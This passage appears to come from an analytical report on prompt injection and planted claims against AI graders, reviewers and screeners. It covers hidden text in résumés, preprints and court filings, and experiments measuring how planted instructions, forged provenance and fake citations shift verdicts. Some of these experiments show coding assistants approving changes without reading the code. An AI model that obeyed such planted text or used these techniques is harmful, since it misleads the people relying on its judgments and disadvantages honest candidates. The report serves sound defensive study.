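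PromptArmor and PromptGuard rarely raised false alarms, but they missed nearly everything. Both look mainly for instructions. If the 100 test cases had the same mix as the dataset they came from, only nine or ten contained a planted instruction, so finding seven or five may be respectable for the task these detectors were designed for. A hidden list of programming tools has the same wording as a visible one. Once extraction software has reduced the page to plain text, a detector that receives only that text cannot distinguish a list that was white on white from one that was visible.

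The test does not show how well the hireEZ detectors would compare, because Zhang and colleagues took the 100 manipulated résumés from cases that both of their detectors had flagged. The method also requires an original page to compare with the extracted text. The college would have one if applicants upload PDFs, but not if they paste their essays into a web form.

None of these figures measures how often manipulation succeeds. The résumé data did not include hiring decisions, and Zhang and colleagues chose not to test attacks on live screening systems because doing so could have harmed applicants. A manipulation rate of 1% therefore does not mean that 1% of shortlist places went to the wrong person. Researchers have examined the effect on rankings only in controlled experiments.

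### Hidden instructions in research papers

Planted instructions are much more prominent in the incidents that have become public. In July 2025, hidden text came to light in manuscripts on arXiv, a website where researchers share papers, often before peer review. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) analysed 18 of these manuscripts. Some contained a short demand for a positive review, while others gave detailed instructions for assessing the paper. One author defended the text as a trap for reviewers who used AI against the rules. Lin rejects this defence because the instructions consistently favoured the authors. A trap could have asked for a harmless code word instead.

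Nobody has established whether a model read any of this text in an actual review, or whether any paper was accepted because of it. Reviews are often confidential, and a reviewer who has broken the rules by giving a paper to a chatbot has little reason to admit it. Controlled experiments can show how such text affects a model, but not how often reviewers give a model papers that contain it.

### Hidden instructions in court filings

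Court cases are better documented. On 12 May 2026 a labour court in Parauapebas, in the Brazilian state of Pará, penalised two lawyers for hiding white text in a petition that instructed AI systems to contest it only superficially and not to challenge its documents. According to a notice from Brazil's labour courts, which appears in English in the AI Incident Database's *Hidden Prompt Injection in Brazilian Labor-Court Petition Reportedly Tried to Manipulate Galileu* (2026), the courts' own AI tool, Galileu, detected the hidden text, alerted the user and kept the text from further processing. The judge examined the passage himself before acting on the alert.

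The planted text did not change the outcome. The defendant never answered the claim, so the plaintiff won by default, according to Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection*. The text may also have been aimed at the other side, whose job is to contest the petition. The Brazilian law firm Elias, Matias Advogados, in *Institutional AI and Sanctions* (2026), interprets it as an attempt to make any AI tool in the case prepare a weak defence. Smith (2026), in *Mitigating The Risks Of Prompt Injection*, thinks the opposing solicitor is more likely than the judge to run a party's document through AI.

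The fine was 10% of the value of the claim. Sagin, in *Quando a petição vira armadilha*, puts the claim at R$842,500.87, so the fine was about R$84,250, or roughly $16,000. The court also reported the lawyers to the bar association. The labour court of Bahia fined another lawyer after Galileu again detected a hidden prompt, according to the OECD's *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident monitor.

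A week before the Parauapebas ruling, the judiciary of the state of Minas Gerais issued guidance on such cases, CIJMG's *O fenômeno do prompt oculto como nova modalidade de litigância de má-fé* (2026). It treats hidden prompts as bad-faith litigation, an offence against the dignity of justice and, in serious cases, potentially the crime of procedural fraud. Under the guidance, a judge should ask the party whether the petition contains a hidden prompt before imposing a fine for the offence against dignity. In July, CIJAC's *Adesão à Nota Técnica CIJMG Nº 19/2026* (2026) extended the same guidance to the courts of Acre.

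Two parts of this guidance look risky. It recommends a standing prompt that tells a drafting model, if it finds an injection, to write a section condemning the party and setting the maximum fine. Galileu reported only the technical facts, which seems wiser. A model that mistook a leftover watermark for an attack would otherwise give the judge a written condemnation based on that mistake. The guidance also relies on staff to neutralise any remaining injection by reading the model's text critically. Yet one of its examples is a planted instruction to leave the other side's arguments out of a summary, and a person who reads only the summary may not notice that they are missing.

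### Punishing the attempt

In late July 2026, a man representing himself in a Connecticut lawsuit against the New York Bariatric Group filed a motion that contained instructions in tiny white type. They told any AI system reviewing the motion to agree with him and to treat a clerk's earlier ruling as an error. No model at the court read the instructions. *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (Koebler, 2026) quotes the court's order, which explained that unusual white space had revealed the text. The plaintiff hid more messages after the court warned him, and again on the morning of the hearing.

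In the 6 August decision, quoted in Berman's (2026) *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection*, Judge Walter Spader stated that the court does not use AI to review filings and that the hidden text had no effect on any ruling. Mondaq's *Connecticut Court Sanctions Litigant For Hidden “Prompt-Injection” Text In Filings* adds that he had denied the motion after reading a printed copy. He still imposed a sanction, writing that "the wrong lies in the attempt". He compared the hidden text to a private conversation with the judge, which the other side can neither hear nor answer. The plaintiff may continue his case but must now file on paper.

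The plaintiff said he had been auditing the court's use of AI and that the later messages were a joke. The judge did not believe him. His audit explanation has the same weakness as the preprint author's, because an audit would not have required the model to take his side.

Mondaq notes that Connecticut had introduced a rule in June 2026 requiring people to verify what their own AI tools produce. Spader observed that such a rule catches unreliable output but does not cover someone who manipulates the input, so he relied on the court's inherent authority and the general duty of candour. Bush and Gray (2026), in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*, describe the ruling as apparently the first American sanction for prompt injection aimed at a court.

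According to The Insider's *Житель Коннектикута (США) спрятал в судебных документах невидимые инструкции для ИИ*, journalists at 404 Media later gave the motion to ChatGPT and asked for a ruling. ChatGPT ruled against the motion. When they asked about hidden instructions, it replied that it had noticed and ignored them, but that they were a reason to doubt the plaintiff's good faith. If that doubt affected the ruling, the hidden text did influence the model, but against the plaintiff. A single test without a clean copy of the motion for comparison cannot show whether this happened, and a model's account of what it ignored is weak evidence.

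Neither the Parauapebas court nor the Connecticut court needed proof that the hidden text had changed anything. The college could apply the same principle in its admission rules by banning hidden instructions themselves. It would need only the uploaded file to enforce that ban, whereas enforcing a ban on manipulating the grade would require proof of what the grade would otherwise have been.

### Companies that plant recommendations

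Businesses also plant text to influence what AI assistants recommend. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found about 50 different prompts of this kind. They came from 31 real companies, not criminal hackers, in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and legal services.

The prompts were in links behind buttons that offered to summarise a page with AI. Clicking a button opens the user's assistant with the prompt from the link. The prompt asks for the summary, but it also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source, and some versions add paragraphs of advertising. Many assistants keep memories between conversations, so a planted claim could affect a recommendation weeks later, when the user has forgotten the button. Free software can produce these links, and its makers advertise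 it as a way to increase a website's presence in AI memory.

Unlike the text planted in the résumé and the court filing, this text reaches the model as if the user had typed it, so separating the user's instructions from outside documents would not help. These prompts are easier to find than hidden skills, though, because they have to tell the assistant to store something. Microsoft therefore recommends searching links for words such as "remember" or "trusted source", but a company that chose different words would escape the search.

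Microsoft counted prompts and companies, not how many users clicked the links or how many assistants followed the prompts. It does not report how many links it examined, so its figures give no rate to compare with the 1% of résumés. The researchers used a fictional website to illustrate how one click could add the site to an assistant's list of trusted sources. They note that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases they could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier in Microsoft's Copilot. They did not measure whether any real recommendation or purchase changed. Their example of a finance chief who commits millions to a supplier on a manipulated assistant's advice is hypothetical.

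## Testing whether a judge obeys planted instructions

Applicants, authors and litigants have all planted instructions, but the incidents seldom show whether the instructions worked, because nobody knows what verdict the judge would have given without them. A tester can find out by planting an instruction in a copy of a document, giving both versions to the same judge with the same rubric and settings, and comparing the verdicts. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) tests AI paper reviewers this way, and also varies the location, repetition and wording of the planted text.

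### Comparing a document with its own copy

If the college grades the same 50 essays with and without the planted instruction, the quality of each essay affects both grades equally. If it instead compared the average grade of 50 essays containing the instruction with that of 50 other essays, one group might contain better essays. That difference could hide a half-point effect or make the instruction appear to have an effect when it has none.

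The judge may still grade the same essay differently from one run to the next. If an essay passes with probability p without the planted text and with probability q with it, a single clean run and a single manipulated run will disagree with probability

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p).

Suppose an essay passes with probability p without the planted text and q with it. If the text has no effect, q equals p, and a single run of each version will give different verdicts with probability 2p(1 − p). That is 50% for an essay that passes half the time and 18% for one that passes nine times in ten. A tester who counted every disagreement as a successful attack would therefore count some that were only chance. The influence of the text is q − p, so the tester needs several runs of each version to estimate it.

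The planted text should appear in several places, since models differ in which part of a document influences them most. Planted text also lengthens the document, so a careful tester adds harmless filler to the clean copy to match its length, as Wu and Lim did. The file should go through the same extraction software as a real submission, because hidden text that the software drops never reaches the judge.

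To measure the effect of a planted instruction, testers need documents whose verdict without it leaves room for change. In *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, simple planted instructions raised acceptance to as much as 100%, but many of the models already favoured acceptance more than 95% of the time, so the instructions could add less than 5 percentage points. Testers can avoid this by using documents that deserve a poor verdict. *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models* used three altered versions of a urology paper, with a flaw in the methods, the results or the discussion. The experiment ran every condition 30 times, though on three small models that are now old.

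An injection should count as successful only if it changes the score or decision, because a judge may quote the planted text or write a warmer commentary and still give the same grade.

### The Wharton grading study

The most thorough test on essays is *This is an Excellent Paper* (Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), from the Wharton business school. It used 72 student papers in English, biology, psychology and political science, and 72 much longer research papers from SSRN, a preprint website. The judges scored each paper from 0 to 2 on clarity of purpose, structure, evidence, depth of analysis and writing, for a maximum of 10 points. The researchers designed the scoring so that papers without planted instructions would score near the middle of the scale.

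The study used two planted instructions. One was a single sentence asking for full points, and the other was a long paragraph that claimed authority over all earlier instructions and demanded a perfect score on every criterion. Each appeared at the beginning, middle or end of the paper, making six conditions, and a seventh had no planted text. Each judge graded each of the 144 papers ten times in every condition, or 144 × 7 × 10 = 10,080 times. The frontier models, the most capable then available, were Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 was tested both with and without a little reasoning before the grade, and the resulting four set-ups account for the roughly 40,000 trials the study reports. The older and smaller GPT-4o mini adds about 10,000 more.

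Planted instructions raised the grades given by the frontier models by 2.6 percentage points on average, or about a quarter of a point out of 10. Claude Opus 4.5's grades hardly changed in any condition. GPT-5.2's changed slightly in some conditions, with and without reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro's grades rose by more than 10 percentage points when the long paragraph was at the beginning or in the middle of a research paper, but the paragraph had no effect at the end. GPT-4o mini's grades rose by nearly 20 percentage points on average, and for this model the long paragraph worked best at the end. A tester who planted text only at the end would have missed Gemini's weakness.

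The long paragraph had more than twice the effect of the single sentence on the frontier models and up to six times the effect on GPT-4o mini. The paragraph differed from the sentence in length, tone and detail, so the study can't show which of these mattered.

Wanjura and colleagues call the average effect on frontier models negligible for most practical grading purposes. That is fair for feedback on a draft, but less so for admission with a pass mark. Suppose every applicant to the college planted text in their essay, the text added a point to one essay in four, and 15% of essays deserved exactly 5 points. About 4% of all applicants would then reach the pass mark of 6 without deserving to. The study reports average scores, not how many papers would have crossed a threshold, so the college would have to measure this on its own essays.

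GPT-4o mini, the judge that planted text influenced most, also extracted the numerical grade from every judge's reply, which could have distorted the scores. If a reply quoted the demand for full points, GPT-4o mini might have recorded the wrong number. This is unlikely to have changed the frontier models' averages much, because they mentioned planted text in only 1.4% of trials.

### Fourteen decision models and four generative judges

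Subramanian's comparison from late 2026 tested newer judges on pairs of answers instead of essays. He took 150 pairs from JudgeBench, where one answer is correct and the other is wrong, and 150 from LLMBar, where one answer follows the user's instructions better. He appended a note to the worse answer in each pair, with a planted claim that somebody had verified the answer and a planted instruction for the evaluator to prefer it. In the rubric, he told every judge to ignore instructions and claims about grading inside the answers. An attack succeeded if a judge that had chosen correctly without the note chose wrongly with it.

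The note rarely reversed correct verdicts from the four main generative judges, which are language models that write their verdicts as text. It reversed 2.3% of correct verdicts for Claude Haiku 5.5 and for GPT-5.6 without reasoning, 1.1% for GPT-5.6 with reasoning, and 0.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. Results for the 14 decision models varied far more. The table shows each model's accuracy on JudgeBench without the note, and how many correct verdicts the note reversed under two ways of asking.

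| Decision model | Correct on JudgeBench, no note (%) | Reversed when choosing between two answers (%) | Reversed when using a checklist (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DReX-Max | 83.7 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| d1-ultra | 84.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Microsoft Decision-1 | 74.6 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| d1 | 77.6 | 4.2 | 9.6 |
| pplx-decider 1.2 | 81.1 | 4.7 | 1.2 |
| pplx-flash 1.2 | 70.0 | 16.7 | 5.0 |
| Clef | 76.0 | 17.7 | 6.5 |
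| DReX v1.5 | 69.1 | 17.7 | 12.3 |
| Span-02 | 77.1 | 20.2 | 23.0 |
| Jev 1.14 | 82.3 | 23.3 | 4.9 |
| DReX v2.0 | 77.4 | 27.8 | 22.2 |
| Kev-4B | 66.6 | 32.2 | 24.2 |
| Clef-flash | 68.0 | 40.4 | 16.7 |
| Mercury-Decide | 79.7 | 49.0 | 19.8 |

An operator cannot infer a model's resistance to planted instructions from its accuracy or size. Mercury-Decide was among the more accurate decision models but lost almost half of its correct verdicts, while the less accurate Microsoft Decision-1 lost 3.4%. DReX-Max, pplx-decider and Clef each have 27 billion parameters, but they lost 0.0%, 4.7% and 17.7% of their correct verdicts. Among the three Kev models that Subramanian tested, the rate rose with size, from 23% for the smallest to 36% for the largest.

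The decision-model format is not to blame either. Subramanian compared Kev-4B with Qwen3.5-4B, a generative model of the same size and family as Kev's base model. The note reversed 32.2% of Kev's correct verdicts and 77.3% of Qwen's. A fake system message, written to look as though it came from the operator, reversed 8.8% of Kev's and 42.8% of Qwen's.

The lowest rates in the table rest on very few cases. DReX-Max judged about 86% of its 300 pairs correctly, so only about 260 correct verdicts could be reversed. A rate of 0.4% is a single reversal, and even zero reversals are compatible with a true rate of about 1%. Subramanian judged each item once, but also sent 50 ordinary requests twice to five of the decision models and got the same choice both times in 96% to 100% of cases. Random variation therefore cannot explain a rate of 20% or more.

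Counting only reversals in the attacker's favour misses part of the note's effect. Haiku's accuracy rose from 74.6% to 88.1% when the note was present, apparently because Haiku treated it as evidence against the answer. This helps if the author of the bad answer wrote the note. But a rival who could add such a note to someone else's file could use the same reaction to lower that person's grade. A test should therefore report changes in both directions.

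### Checklists and invented citations

In the last column of the table, the model saw each answer separately. It answered six general yes/no questions about each one, such as whether every factual claim was correct, and three to six more that Haiku had written for the task. The answer with the higher average won. This reduced the note's success rate for eight of the nine vulnerable models, and for Jev the rate fell from 23.3% to 4.9%. One plausible reason is that a note demanding to be rated the better answer contains no instruction for answering a narrow question about completeness or focus.

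Checklists did not help every model. Span-02 became slightly more vulnerable, and d1's rate more than doubled. For DReX-Max, the best model in the table, the checklist raised the success rate of the imitated system message from 5.1% to 21.7%. An operator who adopted checklists because of the result for Jev could make a different model more vulnerable, so each combination of model and question format needs its own test.

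A judge that resists the note can still be swayed by fake citations. In a separate experiment, Subramanian used answers to which other researchers had added fake citations (a book, a quotation or a web address). These changed about 30% of each generative judge's verdicts, including those of Opus 5.5, which had lost only 0.4% of its correct verdicts to the note. Four decision models, including Jev, changed between 18% and 28% of their verdicts.

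The two percentages are not directly comparable. The 30% includes changes in either direction, and because Subramanian did not run the generative judges twice on the same text, some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs. The invented quotations also changed the substance of most answers, according to two models that checked them, so the results for that form are unreliable. Still, the gap is large enough that a low rate for planted instructions is not evidence that a judge also resists false claims.

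### Why tests of peer review give much higher figures

Experiments on paper reviews seem to contradict the Wharton results. In *How to get your paper accepted by an AI reviewer*, Torrielli, Locci and colleagues (2026) hid instructions in 100 papers from the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICLR. All the papers appeared before November 2022, when capable chatbots were not yet widely available. The preprint reports that in 5,600 trials, ChatGPT followed the hidden instructions 78% of the time and Gemini 86%. According to Search Engine Journal's *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*, the version published in the journal *Scientometrics* in July 2026 tested three positions in the document and ran each test five times.

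The researchers uploaded the papers through the ordinary chat websites, as a hurried reviewer might. They disguised the instructions as internal notes that seemed part of the document, or formatted them like system settings with priority levels. Some instructions were meant to elicit praise and some harsh criticism. Others were traps that a conference could set for reviewers who use AI against the rules, such as an instruction to refuse the review or to insert a phrase with special characters that only software would detect.

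The overall rates of 78% and 86% combine all of these, even though a refusal is a different result from a better rating. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Peer Review* (Torrielli, 2025) reports the figures separately. Requests for praise succeeded in 92.9% of trials with ChatGPT and 85.6% with Gemini, while requests for criticism succeeded in 52.8% with ChatGPT and 79% with Gemini. Instructions at the beginning of the document succeeded more often than those at the end, by an average of 13.6 percentage points for ChatGPT and 10 for Gemini.

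The figure for praise is hard to interpret, because a review counted as a success if it gave the requested praise. Chatbots often write favourable reviews unprompted, so some of these successes would probably have occurred with a clean paper. Torrielli compares the tone of the reviews with that of human reviews of the same papers, using a program that rates sentiment from −1 to 1. But human reviews averaged 0.827 for accepted papers and 0.816 for rejected ones, so tone is almost useless for telling whether a reviewer recommends acceptance.

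The results for criticism are stronger evidence. The average tone fell to 0.254 for ChatGPT and to −0.007 for Gemini, far below that of human reviews of rejected papers. Chatbots seldom write reviews this critical unprompted, so the planted text almost certainly caused most of the change. A language model labeled whether each attack succeeded, and its labels look reasonably reliable, since two people checked 7.5% of the sample and the model agreed with them in 95% of cases.

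*Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection*, a study of medical papers, used a better measure, the reviewer's recommendation. Hidden text changed the recommendation in 608 of 720 simulated reviews (84.4%). The rates were 100% for DeepSeek, 97.8% for Gemini, 82.8% for ChatGPT and 57.2% for Claude. Warning the models that papers might contain such text lowered the overall rate only to 76.8%, though Claude's fell to 38.9%. The way Torrielli and colleagues counted successes therefore cannot fully explain why their results differ from Wharton's.

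Several other differences could matter. Wharton's judges had to give 0, 1 or 2 points on each of five criteria, whereas a chatbot asked for a review has much more freedom. Wharton's planted text simply demanded full marks, while Torrielli's looked like part of the document or the system. Chat websites may also use different models and settings from developer interfaces. No published experiment has varied one of these conditions alone, so the cause remains uncertain. A college with a strict rubric and a recent frontier model should expect results closer to Wharton's, and an editor whose reviewers paste papers into a chatbot should expect results closer to Torrielli's.

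Torrielli also argues that training a model to follow instructions more precisely makes it more vulnerable, because it will also follow the wrong ones more precisely. The other tests do not support this as a general rule. GPT-4o mini and Qwen3.5-4B follow instructions less well than the frontier models, but planted text influenced them far more. However, developers may have trained the frontier models specifically to resist injection, which could hide the effect Torrielli describes.

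### Attackers who can search for a better text

The grading, decision-model and peer-review experiments all used texts that the researchers wrote beforehand. If one of these texts changes a judge's verdicts, an applicant could do at least as well by copying it. If it fails, the tester has learned only about that text and perhaps a few similar ones, and an applicant can keep trying others.

Researchers had already shown in 2024 how much an attacker can gain by searching for the most effective text to plant. Shi and colleagues, in *Optimization-based Prompt Injection Attack to LLM-as-a-Judge*, used a program that adjusted a string of tokens step by step until the judge preferred the attacker's answer. Raina, Liusie and Gales, in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, looked for short phrases that would raise the score of almost any text. They found judges that gave absolute scores much easier to manipulate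 than judges that compared two texts. In a comparison, adding points is not enough, because the phrase must also outweigh the quality of the other text and work in both presentation orders.

Those judges are obsolete, so their success rates are weak evidence about current ones. Subramanian's checklists, which assess each answer separately, protected most of the vulnerable models better than a direct comparison did, so comparisons don't always have the advantage. The method of having a program search for the text, instead of writing it by hand, is still relevant.

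How much a search gains depends on whether different texts fail on the same cases. If each text worked with probability s, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k texts worked would be

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ.

If each of 24 texts independently had a 1.8% chance of success, at least one would succeed in 35% of cases. Wu and Lim's search against Jev started from a 1.8% success rate and used 24 variations, but it reached only 3.5%, because in most cases every variation failed. A search over more varied texts might succeed in more cases, so 3.5% isn't an upper limit.

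An attacker also needs feedback to search for a text that works. An applicant who receives one admission decision a year cannot improve a text by trial and error on the college's own grader, but could pay for access to the commercial model the college uses, write a plausible rubric and run the search at home. The organisers of the AAAI-26 conference considered this risk when they tested AI reviews. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) explains that their system used separate prompts for matters such as correctness and significance, but withholds the exact wording so that nobody can optimise an attack against it. Keeping the wording secret makes a search less precise, but offers little protection against a phrase that works with many different prompts.

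Real attackers may also ask for less than researchers do. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reports that Nick Brown, a visiting scholar at Linnaeus University, found an instruction, hidden in a figure of a preprint, to write a balanced but ultimately favourable review. Wharton's texts demanded full marks. A model trained on examples of obvious manipulation may detect such a demand more easily than a modest request, so a test should include both.

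An auditor who wants to know how well a judge would withstand a determined applicant therefore also needs to search for texts that work, and to report how many the search tried and what feedback it used. The auditor should then test the most effective texts on new documents and in fresh runs, and has to repeat the whole test when the supplier releases a new version of the model. The share of correct verdicts that Subramanian's note reversed rose from 17.7% in version 1.5 of DReX to 27.8% in version 2.0.

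## Testing whether planted claims sway a judge

Planted claims are harder to defend against than planted instructions. The college would lose nothing if its grader ignored all instructions in an essay, but without considering any claims, the grader would have to give everyone the same mark. Planted claims were also at least nine times as common as planted instructions in the hidden text that Zhang and colleagues found in résumés.

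*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) calls this judgment manipulation and points out that the attack works even if the model never mistakes data for a command. The paper also proposes that a decision J(q, d), where q is the user's request and d is the untrusted material, should depend only on the content of d that is relevant to the task, so an attacker's irrelevant additions should leave it unchanged. This standard works well for self-praise, which a grader can disregard, but it doesn't help with an invented survey, which is highly relevant to the essay's argument and would deserve points if it were real.

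### Four kinds of planted claim

Suppose the applicant with the weak essay wants more points for evidence. They could invent a fact, such as a rise in shop takings after another town closed its high street to cars, or assert without evidence that the essay is outstanding. They could also forge a source, by citing a study that doesn't exist or two examiners who supposedly praised the essay. Or they could forge provenance, the record of where a piece of text came from. For this, they would lay out a passage like an entry from the college's own database, in the hope that the judge takes it for an examiner's comment.

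Forged provenance misleads a judge about who typed a sentence, and the college's software already has the information needed to correct that mistake. With a forged source, the judge may correctly attribute the sentence to the applicant but still treat the examiners it mentions as real. Somebody has to look outside the essay to expose an invented survey. A bare assertion of quality needs no checking, because the judge can give it no weight.

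*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) divides attacks on judges into just two kinds, instructive attacks and content attacks, which roughly match planted instructions and planted claims. Even so, whether a text is an instruction or a claim can depend on who reads it. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a note that a file has been verified as irrelevant. A human investigator would treat the note as a claim to check, but a model might treat it as an order to skip the file.

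### One sentence of praise among ten résumés

The clearest test of a bare assertion comes from Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*. They asked a model to rank ten synthetic résumés against a job description for an IT support specialist. All the résumés used the same template and met the minimum of five years' experience. In one kind of pool, every candidate had five years, while in the other, half had five and half had ten.

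The researchers then added text near the top or bottom of a single résumé. The text was either a sentence describing the candidate as exceptionally well qualified or an instruction to rank the candidate above all the others, whatever the résumé contained. They ran each set-up 100 times with the résumés in random order, and compared the candidate's rank with and without the added text. The table shows the average number of places gained and, in brackets, how often the candidate rose at all.

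| Candidate with the added text | Model | Praise | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of ten equals | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.16 (86.2%) | 4.09 (85.4%) |
| One of ten equals | GPT-4o-mini | 0.64 (7.4%) | 2.36 (59.7%) |
| Stronger candidate in a mixed pool | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.46 (59.2%) | 1.96 (79.0%) |
| Stronger candidate in a mixed pool | GPT-4o-mini | 0.11 (13.6%) | 1.03 (49.0%) |
| Weaker candidate in a mixed pool | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.04 (41.0%) | 6.50 (93.2%) |
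| Weaker candidate in a mixed pool | GPT-4o-mini | −0.04 (6.8%) | 2.64 (45.6%) |

Among ten equal candidates, DeepSeek-V3.2 gave the praised one almost the largest possible advantage, which is 4.5 places (from the average place, 5.5, to first). GPT-4o-mini largely ignored the praise but often followed the instruction.

GPT-4o-mini's small average gain of 0.64 places came from rare but very large jumps. The praised candidate rose in only 7.4% of rounds, so those rises must have averaged at least 8.6 places out of a possible nine, nearly the whole way from the bottom of the list to the top.

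When ten candidates are equally good, any order is arbitrary, and a sentence of praise cannot move a candidate above a better one. The mixed pools are a stricter test because there it can. If the model ranks the five stronger candidates first when no text is added, the weaker ones hold places 6 to 10, and rising to the top of their own group would gain them 2 places on average. With DeepSeek-V3.2, praise gained them 3.04 places on average, so some must have overtaken stronger candidates. They rose in only 41% of rounds, but when they did, they gained at least 7.4 places on average, which put them in about third place or higher.

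Baxi and colleagues conclude that differences in quality weaken manipulation on average, and that weaker candidates can occasionally outrank stronger ones. This describes the effect of praise fairly well but understates the effect of the instruction on DeepSeek-V3.2. The instruction raised weaker candidates by an average of 6.50 places, when the largest possible average was 7. Stronger candidates gained less partly because a candidate who starts in the top five has few places left to climb.

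### When most candidates do it

Baxi and colleagues also added the text to several résumés at once, with 30 rounds per set-up. When the résumés were of equal quality, the advantage with DeepSeek-V3.2 shrank steadily as more of them contained the text, and was close to zero once about 80% did. GPT-4o-mini showed the same pattern when the added text was the instruction. In mixed pools, the researchers added the text to only one of the two quality groups at a time, and the gains also shrank as more of that group's résumés contained it.

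A ranking would produce this collapse even if the judge remained completely gullible. Suppose that m of ten equal candidates add the text and that the judge always places them above the others. Each of them then gains, on average,

(10 − m)/2

places, and each honest candidate loses m/2. With one manipulator, that person gains 4.5 places and the others lose half a place each. With eight, each manipulator gains only one place, while the two honest candidates lose four places each. Baxi and colleagues describe screening as more resilient when manipulation is widespread, but they did not measure the effect on candidates who add nothing. On this calculation, those candidates lose most when nearly everyone else cheats.

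At present, the realistic case is a single manipulator. If 1% of résumés contain hidden text, fewer than one in 200 pools of ten will include two or more such résumés. With a fixed pass mark like the college's, competition doesn't cancel any of the gains.

The experiment shows that a single unsupported sentence can decide a ranking, but it can't show how often this happens in general. It covers one job and two models, and GPT-4o-mini was already old when the paper appeared. Years of experience were the only measure of quality, and the résumés were otherwise so similar that the added sentence stood out more than it would among real ones. The comparison between praise and instruction is also imperfect, because the instruction was to rank the candidate first, while the praise only described the candidate as exceptional. Baxi and colleagues did not model shortlists, human review or defences.

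### Claims a model can't check, and claims it doesn't check

Breitinger and colleagues study digital forensics, the examination of seized computers and phones, where a suspect may have written much of the evidence. They prepared a disk copy containing two photographs of rhinoceroses and a planted note that looked like the output of an image classifier. The note identified the animals as triceratops and contained an instruction to disregard the earlier label. When the researchers asked a small model, Gemma 4 12B, whether any pictures were classified as rhinos, it answered that none were and cited the note as its reason.

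The model had not seen the photographs because the software connecting it to the evidence returned every file as text. When the researchers let it view the images, it reported that the note contradicted them. Access to the images stopped the attack for one of the two models they tried. The published result comes from a single run. Because the note combined a false claim with an order, the experiment can't show that the claim alone would have swayed the model. The model's answer also mentioned the note, so an attentive investigator could have noticed the problem.

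Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, studied forged provenance in agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. They divide what an agent reads into instructions I, trusted data D_T, such as the sender field that an email service fills in, and untrusted data D_U, such as the text of the email. The attacker can write only in D_U. If the attack succeeds, however, the model responds almost as if the planted text D_A had been part of the trusted data:

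LLM(I, (D_T, D_U ‖ D_A)) ≈ LLM(I, (D_T ‖ D_A, D_U)),

where ‖ means that one text contains the other. With a planted instruction, the model would respond as if D_A had been part of I.

The planted text imitates the layout that separates one record from the next. Conventional software requires the exact separators, so it treats the imitation as ordinary text, but a language model may accept similar ones. Choi and colleagues asked six models simple questions about structured data, such as who had written the first comment. For JSON, a common data format, the models returned the forged answer in 31% to 43% of cases. In a separate test on simulated office and banking tasks, 49.1% of the forged records misled an agent based on GPT-5.2, compared with only 0.2% of the planted instructions.

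In one of their demonstrations on real products, they asked three coding assistants, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, to review a proposed change to a program and accept it if it was safe. The description submitted with the change contained a fake record of an inspection that had found only harmless code. The assistants treated the inspection as finished and accepted the change without reading the real code. Their reasoning would have seemed sensible to someone who read nothing else, even though the code it assessed wasn't part of the change.

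A model that accepts a false note as the output of a trusted tool may not check it, even when it could. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, asked models to find security flaws in functions (short sections of a program) and gave them notes presented as the results of an automated analysis. Some notes falsely stated that the code contained a necessary safety check, and others that a check was missing. Reading the function was enough to refute either kind. For comparison, the models also received true notes about the same parts of the code.

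The DeepSeek model deepseek-chat detected 75% of the flawed functions when the notes were true and 64% when they gave false assurances. In a follow-up experiment, detection fell by between 13 and 19 percentage points for four of seven models. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy on safe functions, and deepseek-chat's accuracy rose from 67% to 79% because the alarm led it to look for the check and find it. A judge may therefore scrutinize a planted assurance less than a planted accusation, which matters because most people who plant claims want approval.

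### Eight code reviewers that hardly reacted

*LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, 2026) found nearly the opposite. Thornton wrote 100 short programs, each with one known security flaw, and asked eight models to review them with and without misleading comments. The main set of comments combined forged sources with an instruction. They claimed that a security team had audited the code, cited invented records, and told the reviewer not to report the flaw.

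The comments hardly changed how many flaws the models found. Claude Opus 4.6 found 95% of the flaws without comments and 94% with them, and GPT-5.2 went from 93.0% to 91.9%. The largest drop was about 4 percentage points, for Perplexity's Sonar Pro. DeepSeek Chat and two of the three open-source models found slightly more flaws with the comments present. None of the differences was statistically significant. More elaborate claims, tested on 30 of the programs, were no more effective.

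The evidence is stronger for the commercial models than for the open-source ones. For each model, Thornton compared the number of flaws it missed only with comments to the number it missed only without them. The commercial models changed few verdicts, so the result would have been statistically significant if a model had missed six flaws only with comments and none only without them. The open-source models each changed 22 to 29 verdicts, in both directions, so a significant result would have required a net loss of about 11 to 13 flaws with comments. Thornton ran each case only once, so ordinary variation between runs could have produced many of these changes and hidden a moderate effect.

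The scoring method could also have hidden an effect. A reply counted as a detection if it contained a keyword for the flaw, but a comment denying the flaw may contain the same keyword. A model that repeated the comment and agreed with it could have received credit for finding the flaw. Thornton argues that scoring errors cancel out because he used the same keywords in both conditions, but this error can occur only in the condition with comments. He checked 14 replies to the more elaborate comments and found one that repeated the comment in this way. Fourteen replies are too few to rule out a difference of several percentage points, though a collapse in detection would still have been visible.

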